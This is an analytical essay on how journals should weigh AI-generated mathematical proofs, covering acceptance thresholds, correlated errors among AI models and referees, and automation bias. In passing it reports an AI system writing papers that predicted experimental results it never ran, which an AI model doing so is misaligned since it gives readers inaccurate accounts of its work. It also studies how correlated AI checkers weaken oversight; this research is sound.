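Suppose a journal has checked a result and believes it is right with probability p. Let A be the cost of false acceptance, which is treating a wrong result as established, and let R be the cost of false rejection, which is refusing or delaying a correct one. Both are extra costs compared with making the right decision.

If the journal accepts the result, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A. If it rejects the result, the expected cost is pR. Accepting is cheaper when

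(1 − p)A < pR.

Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + R), so the journal should accept when

p > A/(A + R).

If accepting a wrong result is as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Only the ratio matters, so the threshold stays the same if both mistakes become twice as bad.

The formula gives one way to interpret the *Annals of Mathematics*' hesitation over the Kepler conjecture. The referees said they were 99% certain of the proof. If that was a real probability, holding the paper back over doubts about correctness made sense only if accepting a false proof would have done more than 99 times as much harm as delaying a correct one. An editor might believe that about a famous theorem in a leading journal. But the referees had not calculated the 99%, and the editors may have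 doubted it.

The inequality has no term for provenance, which can matter only by changing p, A or R. The low scores in First Proof are a reason to start with a lower p for an unfiltered AI proof, and therefore to check it more. They do not justify a higher threshold, which would require a higher ratio of A to R for machine-generated results than for human ones.

### Who decides what a mistake costs

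Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner made the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He concluded that scientists can't avoid value judgements in their work.

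Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever acts on it. One of his examples was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more confidence than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so no single decision to accept the batch as safe would suit both.

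Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.98 has accepted a claim about the strength of the evidence, and that this claim could also be wrong. The problem applies to the samples above, where the probability depends on earlier decisions about what to count as an error.

Heather Douglas developed this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She described studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling borderline slides cancerous risks overstating the danger of dioxin, while calling them non-cancerous risks understating it. The consequences of error therefore affect how researchers describe their evidence, before they accept or reject a hypothesis.

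Applying Gehrunger's categories requires the same kind of judgement. About 6% of the earlier papers had a false main theorem if only major errors count, and 64% did if minor errors and edge cases count too. A mathematician who wants the idea behind a theorem can ignore a missing assumption that everyone would supply, but it matters to someone who feeds the exact statement into a program, because the program will apply it to the cases where it fails. So p depends on which of these readers the journal is meant for.

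Jeffrey's advice can work for a single expert who has time to weigh the evidence. A community has more trouble following it, since most people who cite a theorem have never studied its proof. Torsten Wilholt, in *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013), argued that scientists solve this problem with shared conventions, such as the usual levels of statistical significance. A convention sets the same balance between the two kinds of error for everybody. That balance may not be the best one for a particular reader, but readers know roughly what standard a published result has met and don't have to investigate each author's attitude to risk.

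Wilholt's argument favours a common threshold for human and machine-generated results. If journals required 99% confidence in one and 90% in the other, a reader would need to know whether a human or a machine produced each cited theorem before deciding how far to trust it, and authors don't always disclose that. But a common threshold doesn't require identical checks, because journals can only maintain a convention about reliability if they check weak submissions more than strong ones.

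### The same threshold with different checking

The numbers in this example are invented. A journal's review catches 70% of wrong results and passes 95% of right ones. The journal receives 1,000 human papers, 95% of them right, and 1,000 machine-generated papers, 30% of them right.

Review passes about 903 of the 950 correct human papers and 15 (30%) of the 50 wrong ones, so an accepted human paper is right with probability 903/918, or about 0.98. Review also passes 285 of the 300 correct machine-generated papers and 210 of the 700 wrong ones, so an accepted machine-generated paper is right with probability 285/495, or about 0.58.

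Now suppose that A is nine times R, so the threshold is 0.9 for both groups. The share of accepted papers that are right is well above 0.9 for human papers and far below it for machine-generated ones. To raise the machine-generated share to 0.9, the journal could accept no more than about 32 wrong papers along with the 285 right ones. Its review would have to catch a little over 95% of wrong papers instead of 70%.

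| Share right before review | Review | Right papers accepted | Wrong papers accepted | Chance that an accepted paper is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | catches 70% of errors | 903 | 15 | 0.98 |
| 30% | catches 70% of errors | 285 | 210 | 0.58 |
| 30% | catches about 95% of errors | 285 | 32 | 0.90 |
| 30% | three separate reviews, each catching 70% | 257 | 19 | 0.93 |

Requiring a paper to pass three ordinary reviews also reaches the threshold, as the last row shows, but only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Together they reject 43 correct papers instead of 15, because each has a separate chance to reject a good one.

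If a false rejection costs 1 unit and a false acceptance costs 9, accepting every machine-generated paper that passes one review costs 1,905 units, while refusing all 1,000 papers costs only 300. Requiring three reviews lowers the cost to about 213 units, 87 less than refusing every paper, so considering the papers is worthwhile if the extra reviewing costs less than 87 units. When reviewers are scarce, it may cost more, and a journal could then reasonably ask the sender for stronger evidence before it looks at the paper.

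Whether a journal should keep checking depends on what the next check costs and how many mistakes it would prevent, not on whether the papers already meet the threshold. The human papers are right 95% of the time before anyone reads them, so they would pass a threshold of 0.9 with no review. But accepting them unread would cost 450 units, and one review reduces that to about 183.

Treating "machine-generated" as a single category can also mislead the journal. Suppose a quarter of the 1,000 papers come from a laboratory that is right 90% of the time, and the rest come from people who submit whatever a chatbot gives them and are right 10% of the time. The overall share of correct papers is still 30%. After passing one review, a paper from the laboratory is about 97% likely to be right, compared with about 26% for a paper from the other group. A rule based only on AI use would be too strict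 for the laboratory or too lenient for the other group.

With a stronger check, the share of papers that are right beforehand matters much less. Suppose a check passes 95% of right papers and only one in 10,000 wrong ones. If 30% of machine-generated papers are right before the check, one that passes is more than 99.9% likely to be right. For the same reason, there is little need to ask who wrote a formal proof if it is sound and proves the intended statement.

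### Whether machine errors cost more

A higher threshold for machine-generated results would make sense if accepting wrong ones did more harm, relative to rejecting correct ones, than it does for human results. This might be the case because of the volume of AI research, the speed at which others reuse it, and the lack of an author with a reputation to lose.

arXiv received about 284,000 papers in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, according to its figures quoted in *K2-Horizon*. Submissions from January to September 2026 were 30% higher than in the same period of 2025. These figures cover every field and don't separate AI-written papers from others. If the error rate stays the same, more papers mean more wrong results, but also more correct results that a journal could wrongly refuse. If the costs of both errors grow by the same factor, the threshold A/(A + R) doesn't change.

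A high volume of submissions can still do damage by overloading referees. If a journal gives each paper half the time it used to, its referees may catch 50% of errors instead of 70%, and p falls for everyone's papers. Limiting submissions or adding referees would address this directly, while a higher threshold would only add to the work.

The reuse of results in later papers is a better reason to worry. Suppose a paper relies on ten earlier results, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is about 82%. To raise it to 90%, each result would need about a 99% chance of being right. If the accepted results have only a 58% chance, a paper that uses three of them has about one chance in five that all three are right.

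Machine-generated papers can build on one another before anyone outside has checked the first. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 families in the October release, found manuscripts that depended on others nobody had verified. The two papers that failed because of the sign error are a small example.

Other mathematicians also began using OpenAI's August results within weeks. Sienicki and Sienicki mention two papers, one by Fournier-Facio and one by Kun and Thom, that built on the construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations can't approximate in a certain sense. If the construction had been wrong, their work might have been wasted.

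Fast reuse also has a benefit, because people who use a result may discover that it fails or find separate support for it. One of the August results disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about infinite groups. Zhou independently disproved it too, so the conjecture would still be false even if OpenAI's proof had a flaw. Song announced a stronger version of another August result, on how hard certain problems are to solve approximately. If Song's theorem is correct and uses the same definitions, it implies OpenAI's weaker one.

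The harm from a wrong result depends on how much work others base on it before somebody finds the mistake. AI systems may speed up that work, but they can also speed up error-finding. The October sign error was found within a day, while Voevodsky's errors went unnoticed for years. One quick correction doesn't establish a pattern, and a mistake in a less prominent manuscript could go unnoticed for much longer.

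Heavy reuse also increases the harm from false rejection. If ten projects need a theorem and a journal wrongly refuses it, all ten may have to wait. The threshold rises only if building on a wrong theorem would set those projects back more than waiting for a correct one, which is plausible when the work would take years and a further check would take a week. But this is a reason to be stricter about any result that many people are about to use, including a human proof of a famous conjecture. When OpenAI announced its result related to the Riemann hypothesis in October, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had done it would have received "an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Others would have rushed to build on a result that important whoever had proved it.

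An author's reputation mainly affects p, the probability that a paper is right. It doesn't change how much damage a particular wrong theorem does. Mathematicians who announce a false proof may lose the trust of colleagues, so they have a reason to check it first. An AI system has no career to protect, and the October manuscripts name only OpenAI as author. If nobody checks carefully before submitting, more of the papers will be wrong, so p is lower and the journal has to check more.

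As the sender in October, OpenAI had its public reputation at stake. Its spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny, would try to correct errors promptly and would withdraw papers it couldn't repair, as 金融界 reports. The same article describes a protest by the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians, which objected that nobody had asked for this work and called the release a display of power.

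Part of that complaint concerns the work of checking papers, which A and R don't include. A company that can generate papers cheaply may leave that work to others. A sender who bears none of the burden of review also has little reason to hold back weak papers. Requiring senders to check their own work would address both problems without asking journals to be more certain of an AI's theorem than of a person's.

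### The cost of refusing correct results

In mathematics, people rarely refuse a correct result permanently. More often, they wait for further checks, so R is the cost of the delay, which can be very small. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the AI system Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, polynomial maps satisfying a certain condition on their derivatives can always be reversed. The counterexample is an explicit formula in three variables, and according to Liu, others had verified it in Isabelle within a day. Waiting that day did almost no harm. Demanding months of extra review afterwards because an AI had found the formula would have delayed other work without making the result noticeably more certain.

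The delay may last years for long proofs that nobody has formalised, and correct results go unused in the meantime. Someone might reply that R is still smaller for machine-generated results, because an AI system doesn't lose a job or a degree when a journal rejects its paper. If harm to the author makes up half of R, removing it would raise the threshold in the earlier example from 0.9 to about 0.95.

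This is the best argument for a higher threshold, but it depends on counting an author's career as a reason to treat a theorem as true. Careers are a good reason for a journal to be prompt and fair, but they don't affect whether other people can safely use the theorem. Many machine-generated papers also have human authors, including students who may need the publication as much as anyone else.

The harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a result depends more on how the result is used than on its source. A mathematician looking for ideas may waste an afternoon on a false theorem, but could miss a good research project by ignoring a true one. For that use, a probability threshold of 0.5 might be sensible. An engineer who relies on a theorem to show that a control system is safe should want far more certainty, even if a famous professor proved it. A rule based only on source would set the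 same threshold for both people when the theorem is AI-generated.

Mathematicians also have a way to use a result before accepting it. For decades they published theorems that began "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", and readers knew exactly what would fail if the hypothesis were false. An author who needs one of the unverified October results can state it as an assumption in the same way. This lets work continue during the checking, and it limits the harm if the result is wrong, because everyone can see which later theorems depend on it.

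## Shared errors among AI systems

Sending a paper to three reviewers helps most if they miss different errors. If they tend to miss the same ones, their mistakes are correlated, and each extra review adds less than it seems to. AI systems often learn from overlapping text through similar training methods, so an AI referee may overlook the kind of mistake that an AI author makes.

### What a second reviewer adds

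Suppose that each of two reviewers misses an error with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². To allow for correlation, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has variance m(1 − m), and the covariance of the two scores is the chance that both reviewers miss the error, minus m². The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance, so

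P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a more general version for reviewers with different error rates.

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 9% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both will miss it about 22% of the time. The second reviewer then misses 72% of the errors that the first missed, instead of 30%.

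The journal in the earlier example received 300 correct machine-generated papers and 700 wrong ones. After one review, an accepted paper was 58% likely to be right. A second, independent review raises that to 81%. If the two reviewers' mistaken acceptances have a correlation of 0.6, the second review raises it only to 64%, assuming their mistaken rejections are independent.

With three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to work out how often all of them miss the same mistake. For example, there might be four equally common kinds of mistake. All three reviewers miss the first kind, and each also misses one of the other kinds, which the other two catch. Each reviewer then misses half of all mistakes, and any two both miss a quarter, as independent reviewers would. But all three also miss a quarter, twice the eighth expected from independent reviewers.

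In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on about 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted rate, but this ratio is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. Chen's estimated range is 1.7 to 3.4.

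### When one flaw affects many results

Correlation also matters across papers. Suppose an AI system writes 700 papers, about as many as OpenAI released in October, and each is wrong with probability 0.02. The expected number of wrong papers is 14 whether or not the errors are correlated, but correlation changes how far the number can stray from 14. For n papers, each wrong with probability p, and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance is

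np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent errors, which gives a standard deviation of about 4. If ρ is 0.1, the bracket equals 70.9 and the standard deviation is about 31.

A standard deviation that large could mean that 19 batches in 20 contain about 7 wrong papers and the other contains about 150, perhaps because the system mishandles a common type of argument. Someone who had seen only ordinary batches would think the system was right 99% of the time. On a smaller scale, a single sign error invalidated three of the October papers.

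If harm grows in proportion to the number of wrong papers, clustered errors are no reason to demand more confidence in each paper, because the expected number of wrong papers is still 14. Harm could grow faster, though, if 150 failures at once forced a whole field to recheck its recent work. Clustering slightly helps a paper that relies on several results from the same batch. If it relies on ten, the chance that all ten are right is about 86%, compared with 82% if errors are independent.

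When errors cluster, a confirmed error in one paper is also stronger evidence of errors in others. With ρ at 0.1, finding one wrong paper raises the chance that any other paper in the batch is wrong from 2% to nearly 12%. A journal that finds a serious mistake in one machine-generated paper therefore has good reason to recheck others from the same system.

### How often models make the same mistakes

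*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors among AI systems. It used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In HuggingFace's collection, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, and in Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

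On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But when one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

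Those percentages can't go straight into the formula for two reviewers, which depends on how often models fail on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured that directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with a known answer. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. According to the formula, two judges who are each wrong 8% of the time, with errors correlated at that level, are both wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

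Hossain and colleagues also calculated that a panel of n correlated judges provides as much information as roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is 1.4 for these three.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that the models share.

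AI systems also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier work that puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

Agreement seems to grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for developer and, where known, architecture and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models when they compared models of similar ability from different developers. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty on their main test, the correlation between leading models barely changed. These results suggest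 that the trend doesn't arise simply because better models fail only on the hardest questions, where all models fail. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of expert services, assumes that progress removes a model's individual mistakes faster than the ones it shares with other models. That would produce the trend, but nobody has established the cause.

Better models can still be better checkers even though their errors are more correlated. Five weaker, openly available models in Hossain and colleagues' study were right only 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20. Two such models would both be wrong in about 16% of cases, more than three times the figure for the leading models. As models improve, they make fewer shared mistakes, but these make up a growing proportion of the mistakes that remain.

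All these tasks are much simpler than refereeing a research proof, so none of the values of ρ applies directly to journal refereeing. The evidence from mathematics is less precise. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system that writes proofs. In early versions, the same model wrote a proof and then checked it in a separate session. The checker often missed subtle flaws, so the developers made the checking stage more independent.

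### AI referees and AI-written papers

An AI referee could judge AI-written work too leniently because it shares the author's misconceptions. Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine AI judges grade 39 models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

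A referee's miss rate m therefore depends on who made the mistakes. An AI referee that catches 70% of errors in human papers may catch a smaller share in papers by a similar model, and a journal that tests its referee only on human papers won't notice the difference.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, compared 100 complete human papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, with 100 that an AI system wrote on matching topics. Three AI referees each scored all the papers out of ten. On average, they scored the AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher, and their acceptance rates for those papers were 9 to 24 percentage points higher. The AI system had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so the referees were recommending papers whose evidence did not exist, though they may not have been able to tell from the text alone.

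Li and colleagues then showed people the 15 pairs in which the AI referees had favoured the AI-written paper most, without revealing which paper was AI-written. People preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the AI-written one in 33%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, the result doesn't show what people would think of the other 85. DeepSeek models wrote the papers, but GPT-5.5 was the referee that favoured them most, so the AI referees' preference doesn't appear to be just a bias towards their own family of models.

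Data from real conferences suggest otherwise. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three AI conferences and found that, after controlling for paper quality, AI-assisted reviews did not especially favour AI-assisted papers. Without that control, AI-assisted reviews at ICLR added about 0.63 points to the ratings of AI-assisted papers and 0.25 to the ratings of others. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient to weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

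These findings are compatible because Sharma and colleagues mostly studied people who had some help from AI, while Li and colleagues studied papers and reviews that AI had written entirely. A journal that receives many weak machine-generated papers would have a problem in either case, since a referee who is lenient to all weak papers will let through too many of them.

AI referees also agree only partly with one another. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI referees' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human referees' scores. Three AI referees scored 253 submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-led papers. Their scores had a similar correlation, 0.48, but GPT-5 gave an average of 2.3 out of 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the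 use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI referees on 150 papers and found correlations between their rankings that ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

Good referees should agree to some extent, so correlated scores don't show that referees make the same errors. Testing whether AI referees miss the same false step in a proof would require giving them proofs with known mistakes and recording which mistakes each referee missed.

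### People share errors too

Human mathematicians have also made shared mistakes. From the 1880s to the 1930s, the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which studied shapes defined by polynomial equations, proved deep theorems on foundations that later mathematicians judged unsound, and some of its claims were false. Fukui cites Francesco Severi, who presumed that a certain way of classifying collections of points on a surface always produces a finite-dimensional family. David Mumford showed that for many surfaces the family is infinite-dimensional. A second referee from the same school would probably have shared Severi's intuition. Oscar Zariski and André Weil eventually used commutative algebra to rebuild the subject on different foundations.

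Readers can also miss the same error without sharing the author's misconception. Voevodsky's readers missed a wrong key lemma in one important paper and a false claim in another, published in 1991. They trusted him and skipped the same difficult arguments, so more readers with the same habit would have helped very little.

Correlated errors may be more common among AI systems than among people, though they are not in principle a reason to treat AI as a special case. Kohli estimated that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The correlation among the nine models was 0.33 to 0.39 on the same tasks. The people were ordinary annotators, and the "right" answer was whatever most of them chose, so the comparison may make people look better than they are. Two specialists who trained in the same department could have much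 more similar errors.

AI errors could also spread more widely. The Italian school's mistakes affected one branch of mathematics, and outsiders with other methods could find them. A popular AI model writes and checks work in every field at once, so a weakness in how it handles limits, say, could affect analysis, probability and physics in the same month. (Similar models might also narrow the topics that researchers study, which is a separate worry.)

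### Choosing checks that fail differently

There is only weak evidence that using a model from another company as the checker solves the problem of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share depended as much on each model's own error rate as on the correlation. Kohli found that reducing a panel of nine judges to the best one from each family left the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than the full panel provided.

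Models tend to share fewer errors when they differ more. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the six leading models were right 89% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.44, so two of them would both be wrong in about 5.5% of cases. The correlation between the errors of leading models and weaker open models was only 0.07. A leading model paired with a weaker one would share an error in about 4.8% of cases, even though the weaker one is wrong a third of the time. However, this pairing would also produce many more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. Company names are a poor guide to which models share errors, so a journal should test its checkers on papers with known mistakes and pick a combination that rarely misses the same ones.

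Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It can't expose the rest, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

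Changing the method of checking is more promising than changing the model. Suppose an AI referee misses 30% of errors. If a second AI referee also misses 30%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, about 22% of errors get past both. Suppose the second check is instead a numerical test that misses 50% of errors. If it fails for different reasons, so that its misses are independent of the referee's, only 15% of errors get past both.

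*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research in economic theory, recommends verification from a source that the AI author "cannot satisfy by agreement", such as the kernel of a proof assistant. It cites a test in which the best model produced confident proofs of false theorems about 29% of the time. Another language model might accept such a proof because it is written persuasively, but a kernel's result doesn't depend on the writing. Running several independently written kernels guards against bugs in any one of them. The formal statement still needs a separate check, because if one AI system misreads a theorem while translating it into Lean, a similar system may misread it the same way and approve the translation.

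A journal could require at least one check that doesn't depend on the system that produced the result. For an AI-written paper, this might be a formal proof, a calculation by a different method, or a human reader. The same principle could apply to human papers, where the check might be a referee from another school. Editors already try not to choose an author's close collaborators as referees. This standard would be based on risk and wouldn't assume that AI results are worse.

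A human reviewer adds most when they form an opinion before seeing the AI's. The organisers of Agents4Science asked human experts to review papers without seeing the AI reviews. But the experts read only the 79 papers that the AI referees had scored highest, so they could not correct the scores of a good paper that all three AI referees had marked down.

People can detect a shared flaw by reading a small random sample of papers. In the earlier example of 700 papers, 7 are wrong in an ordinary batch and about 150 in a bad one. If people read 20 at random and catch 70% of the errors in them, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one error in a bad batch and a 13% chance in an ordinary one. Finding exactly one error would barely change the chance that the batch is bad, because that result is almost as likely in an ordinary batch. Finding two would raise that chance from 5% to about 60%,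 and the journal should then read more papers before deciding about the rest. Reading the first 20 would take 160 to 200 hours, at eight to ten hours each.

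## How well reviewers catch errors in machine-generated work

Reading a sample of papers helps only if the readers notice the errors. I assumed a 70% catch rate in the earlier examples, but reviewers in one large experiment did much worse. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* three test papers with nine major and five minor errors planted in each. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%.

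Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had enough reasons to reject a paper. But this can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who didn't reject the papers found fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them noticed that the method for assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with over 60% of those who rejected the papers. Training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, reached a similar conclusion after examining ten studies.

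Machine-generated papers could be even harder to review. Smooth writing may hide missing steps, and reviewers may trust the machine too much or stop noticing errors that they rarely encounter.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and check it less carefully than one should. Suppose a journal gives a referee an AI-written report on a paper. If the report misses a flaw in a proof, the referee may skip that step and miss the flaw too. Psychologists call this an omission error. They call it a commission error when the referee repeats a false objection from the report.

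Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and in both individuals and teams. Training and instructions did not prevent it. The review also found that people monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, as is true for most referees.

In one experiment, readers with different amounts of experience rated mammograms with help from a program that the experimenters had set to give wrong ratings in some cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that the readers were right about 80% of the time when the program was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones. The gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, so it doesn't show how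 much worse the readers did with bad advice than they would have done alone.

A mammogram reader judges one image with a suggestion already attached, while a referee spends hours on an argument and has to give reasons for the verdict. The experiment is therefore better evidence about referees who use AI reports, or who see that a paper "comes with Lean code", than about referees who read an AI-written paper without help.

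Asking people to form their own opinion before they see an AI system's may not make them better at spotting its mistakes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested this with doctors and found that it did not improve their oversight of the AI system. Reviews that people write without seeing the AI reviews, as at Agents4Science, are still useful as independent opinions.

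The closest test in peer review took place at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI help or to one that allowed limited help. The policy made almost no difference to scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. However, 22.5% of the reviewers who answered a survey about the ban said they had used AI anyway, so the groups differed less than the organisers intended. Average scores also can't show whether either group missed more errors.

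### Prose that hides a gap

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, explains why errors are hard to find in ordinary scientific writing. An author takes a network of claims, evidence and assumptions and writes it out as a sequence of sentences. Some assumptions go unstated, and words like "therefore" replace explicit links between claims. A referee has to rebuild the network to check whether each claim is supported.

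When a person is unsure of a step in an argument, the writing may become vague or clumsy there, which gives the referee a reason to look closer. A language model can write "it follows immediately" just as smoothly whether or not the step holds.

There is little direct experimental evidence that smooth writing makes referees miss errors. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found, in an experiment with AI-written abstracts, that people who thought an abstract was more readable were also more confident that it was good enough to accept. This is only a correlation, and an abstract contains no proof to check.

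Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. Several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. The remaining text read normally, and no system flagged the omission. Litvak thinks a careful human reviewer would have asked about it, but did not test any human reviewers.

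Referees who look for suspicious sentences will have the same difficulty with a skipped case in a proof, because the omission leaves no sentence to suspect. They have to know which cases the argument needs and notice that one is missing.

### When errors become rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it was there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

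One explanation is that people who keep finding nothing learn to give up sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed few rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. Many of the misses made without that option seem to have been hasty answers rather than failures to see the target.

Experts can also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during this screening than in a later session where cancers were common. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was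 easy.

People may also miss a rare kind of target when other kinds are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A referee who knows the common human mistakes might similarly overlook one that people rarely make.

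These results apply only loosely to refereeing. A visual search takes seconds, while a referee can return to a doubtful step the next day, much like Fleck and Mitroff's participants. But the referees in Greiffenhagen's interviews rarely found a fatal mistake, so they already work in conditions where people tend to stop expecting one. Unfiltered AI proofs are wrong more often, which should make their errors easier to catch. Referees are more likely to miss an error when an AI system has been right for months and they have got used to that.

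Even so, a source that is rarely wrong remains safer than one that is often wrong. Suppose Wolfe's figures applied to a journal that receives 1,000 papers. If half are wrong and the referees miss 7% of those, 35 wrong papers get through. If 1% are wrong and the referees miss 30% of those, only 3 get through. But the journal would be mistaken to assume that its referees still catch 93% of errors after the source has improved.

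### Tests of AI reviewers

AI reviewers have become much better at finding errors since early 2025. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors, in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. All the errors had led to a correction or retraction, and the papers' authors had acknowledged them. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so a reader would have had to check about 16 to find one match.

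A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on 29 of the SPOT errors, all in the equations or proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them with a single request. Google's tool, which splits each paper into segments, checks each one in depth and combines the results, found 89.7%. In a paper about Banach spaces, the single request failed to catch a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

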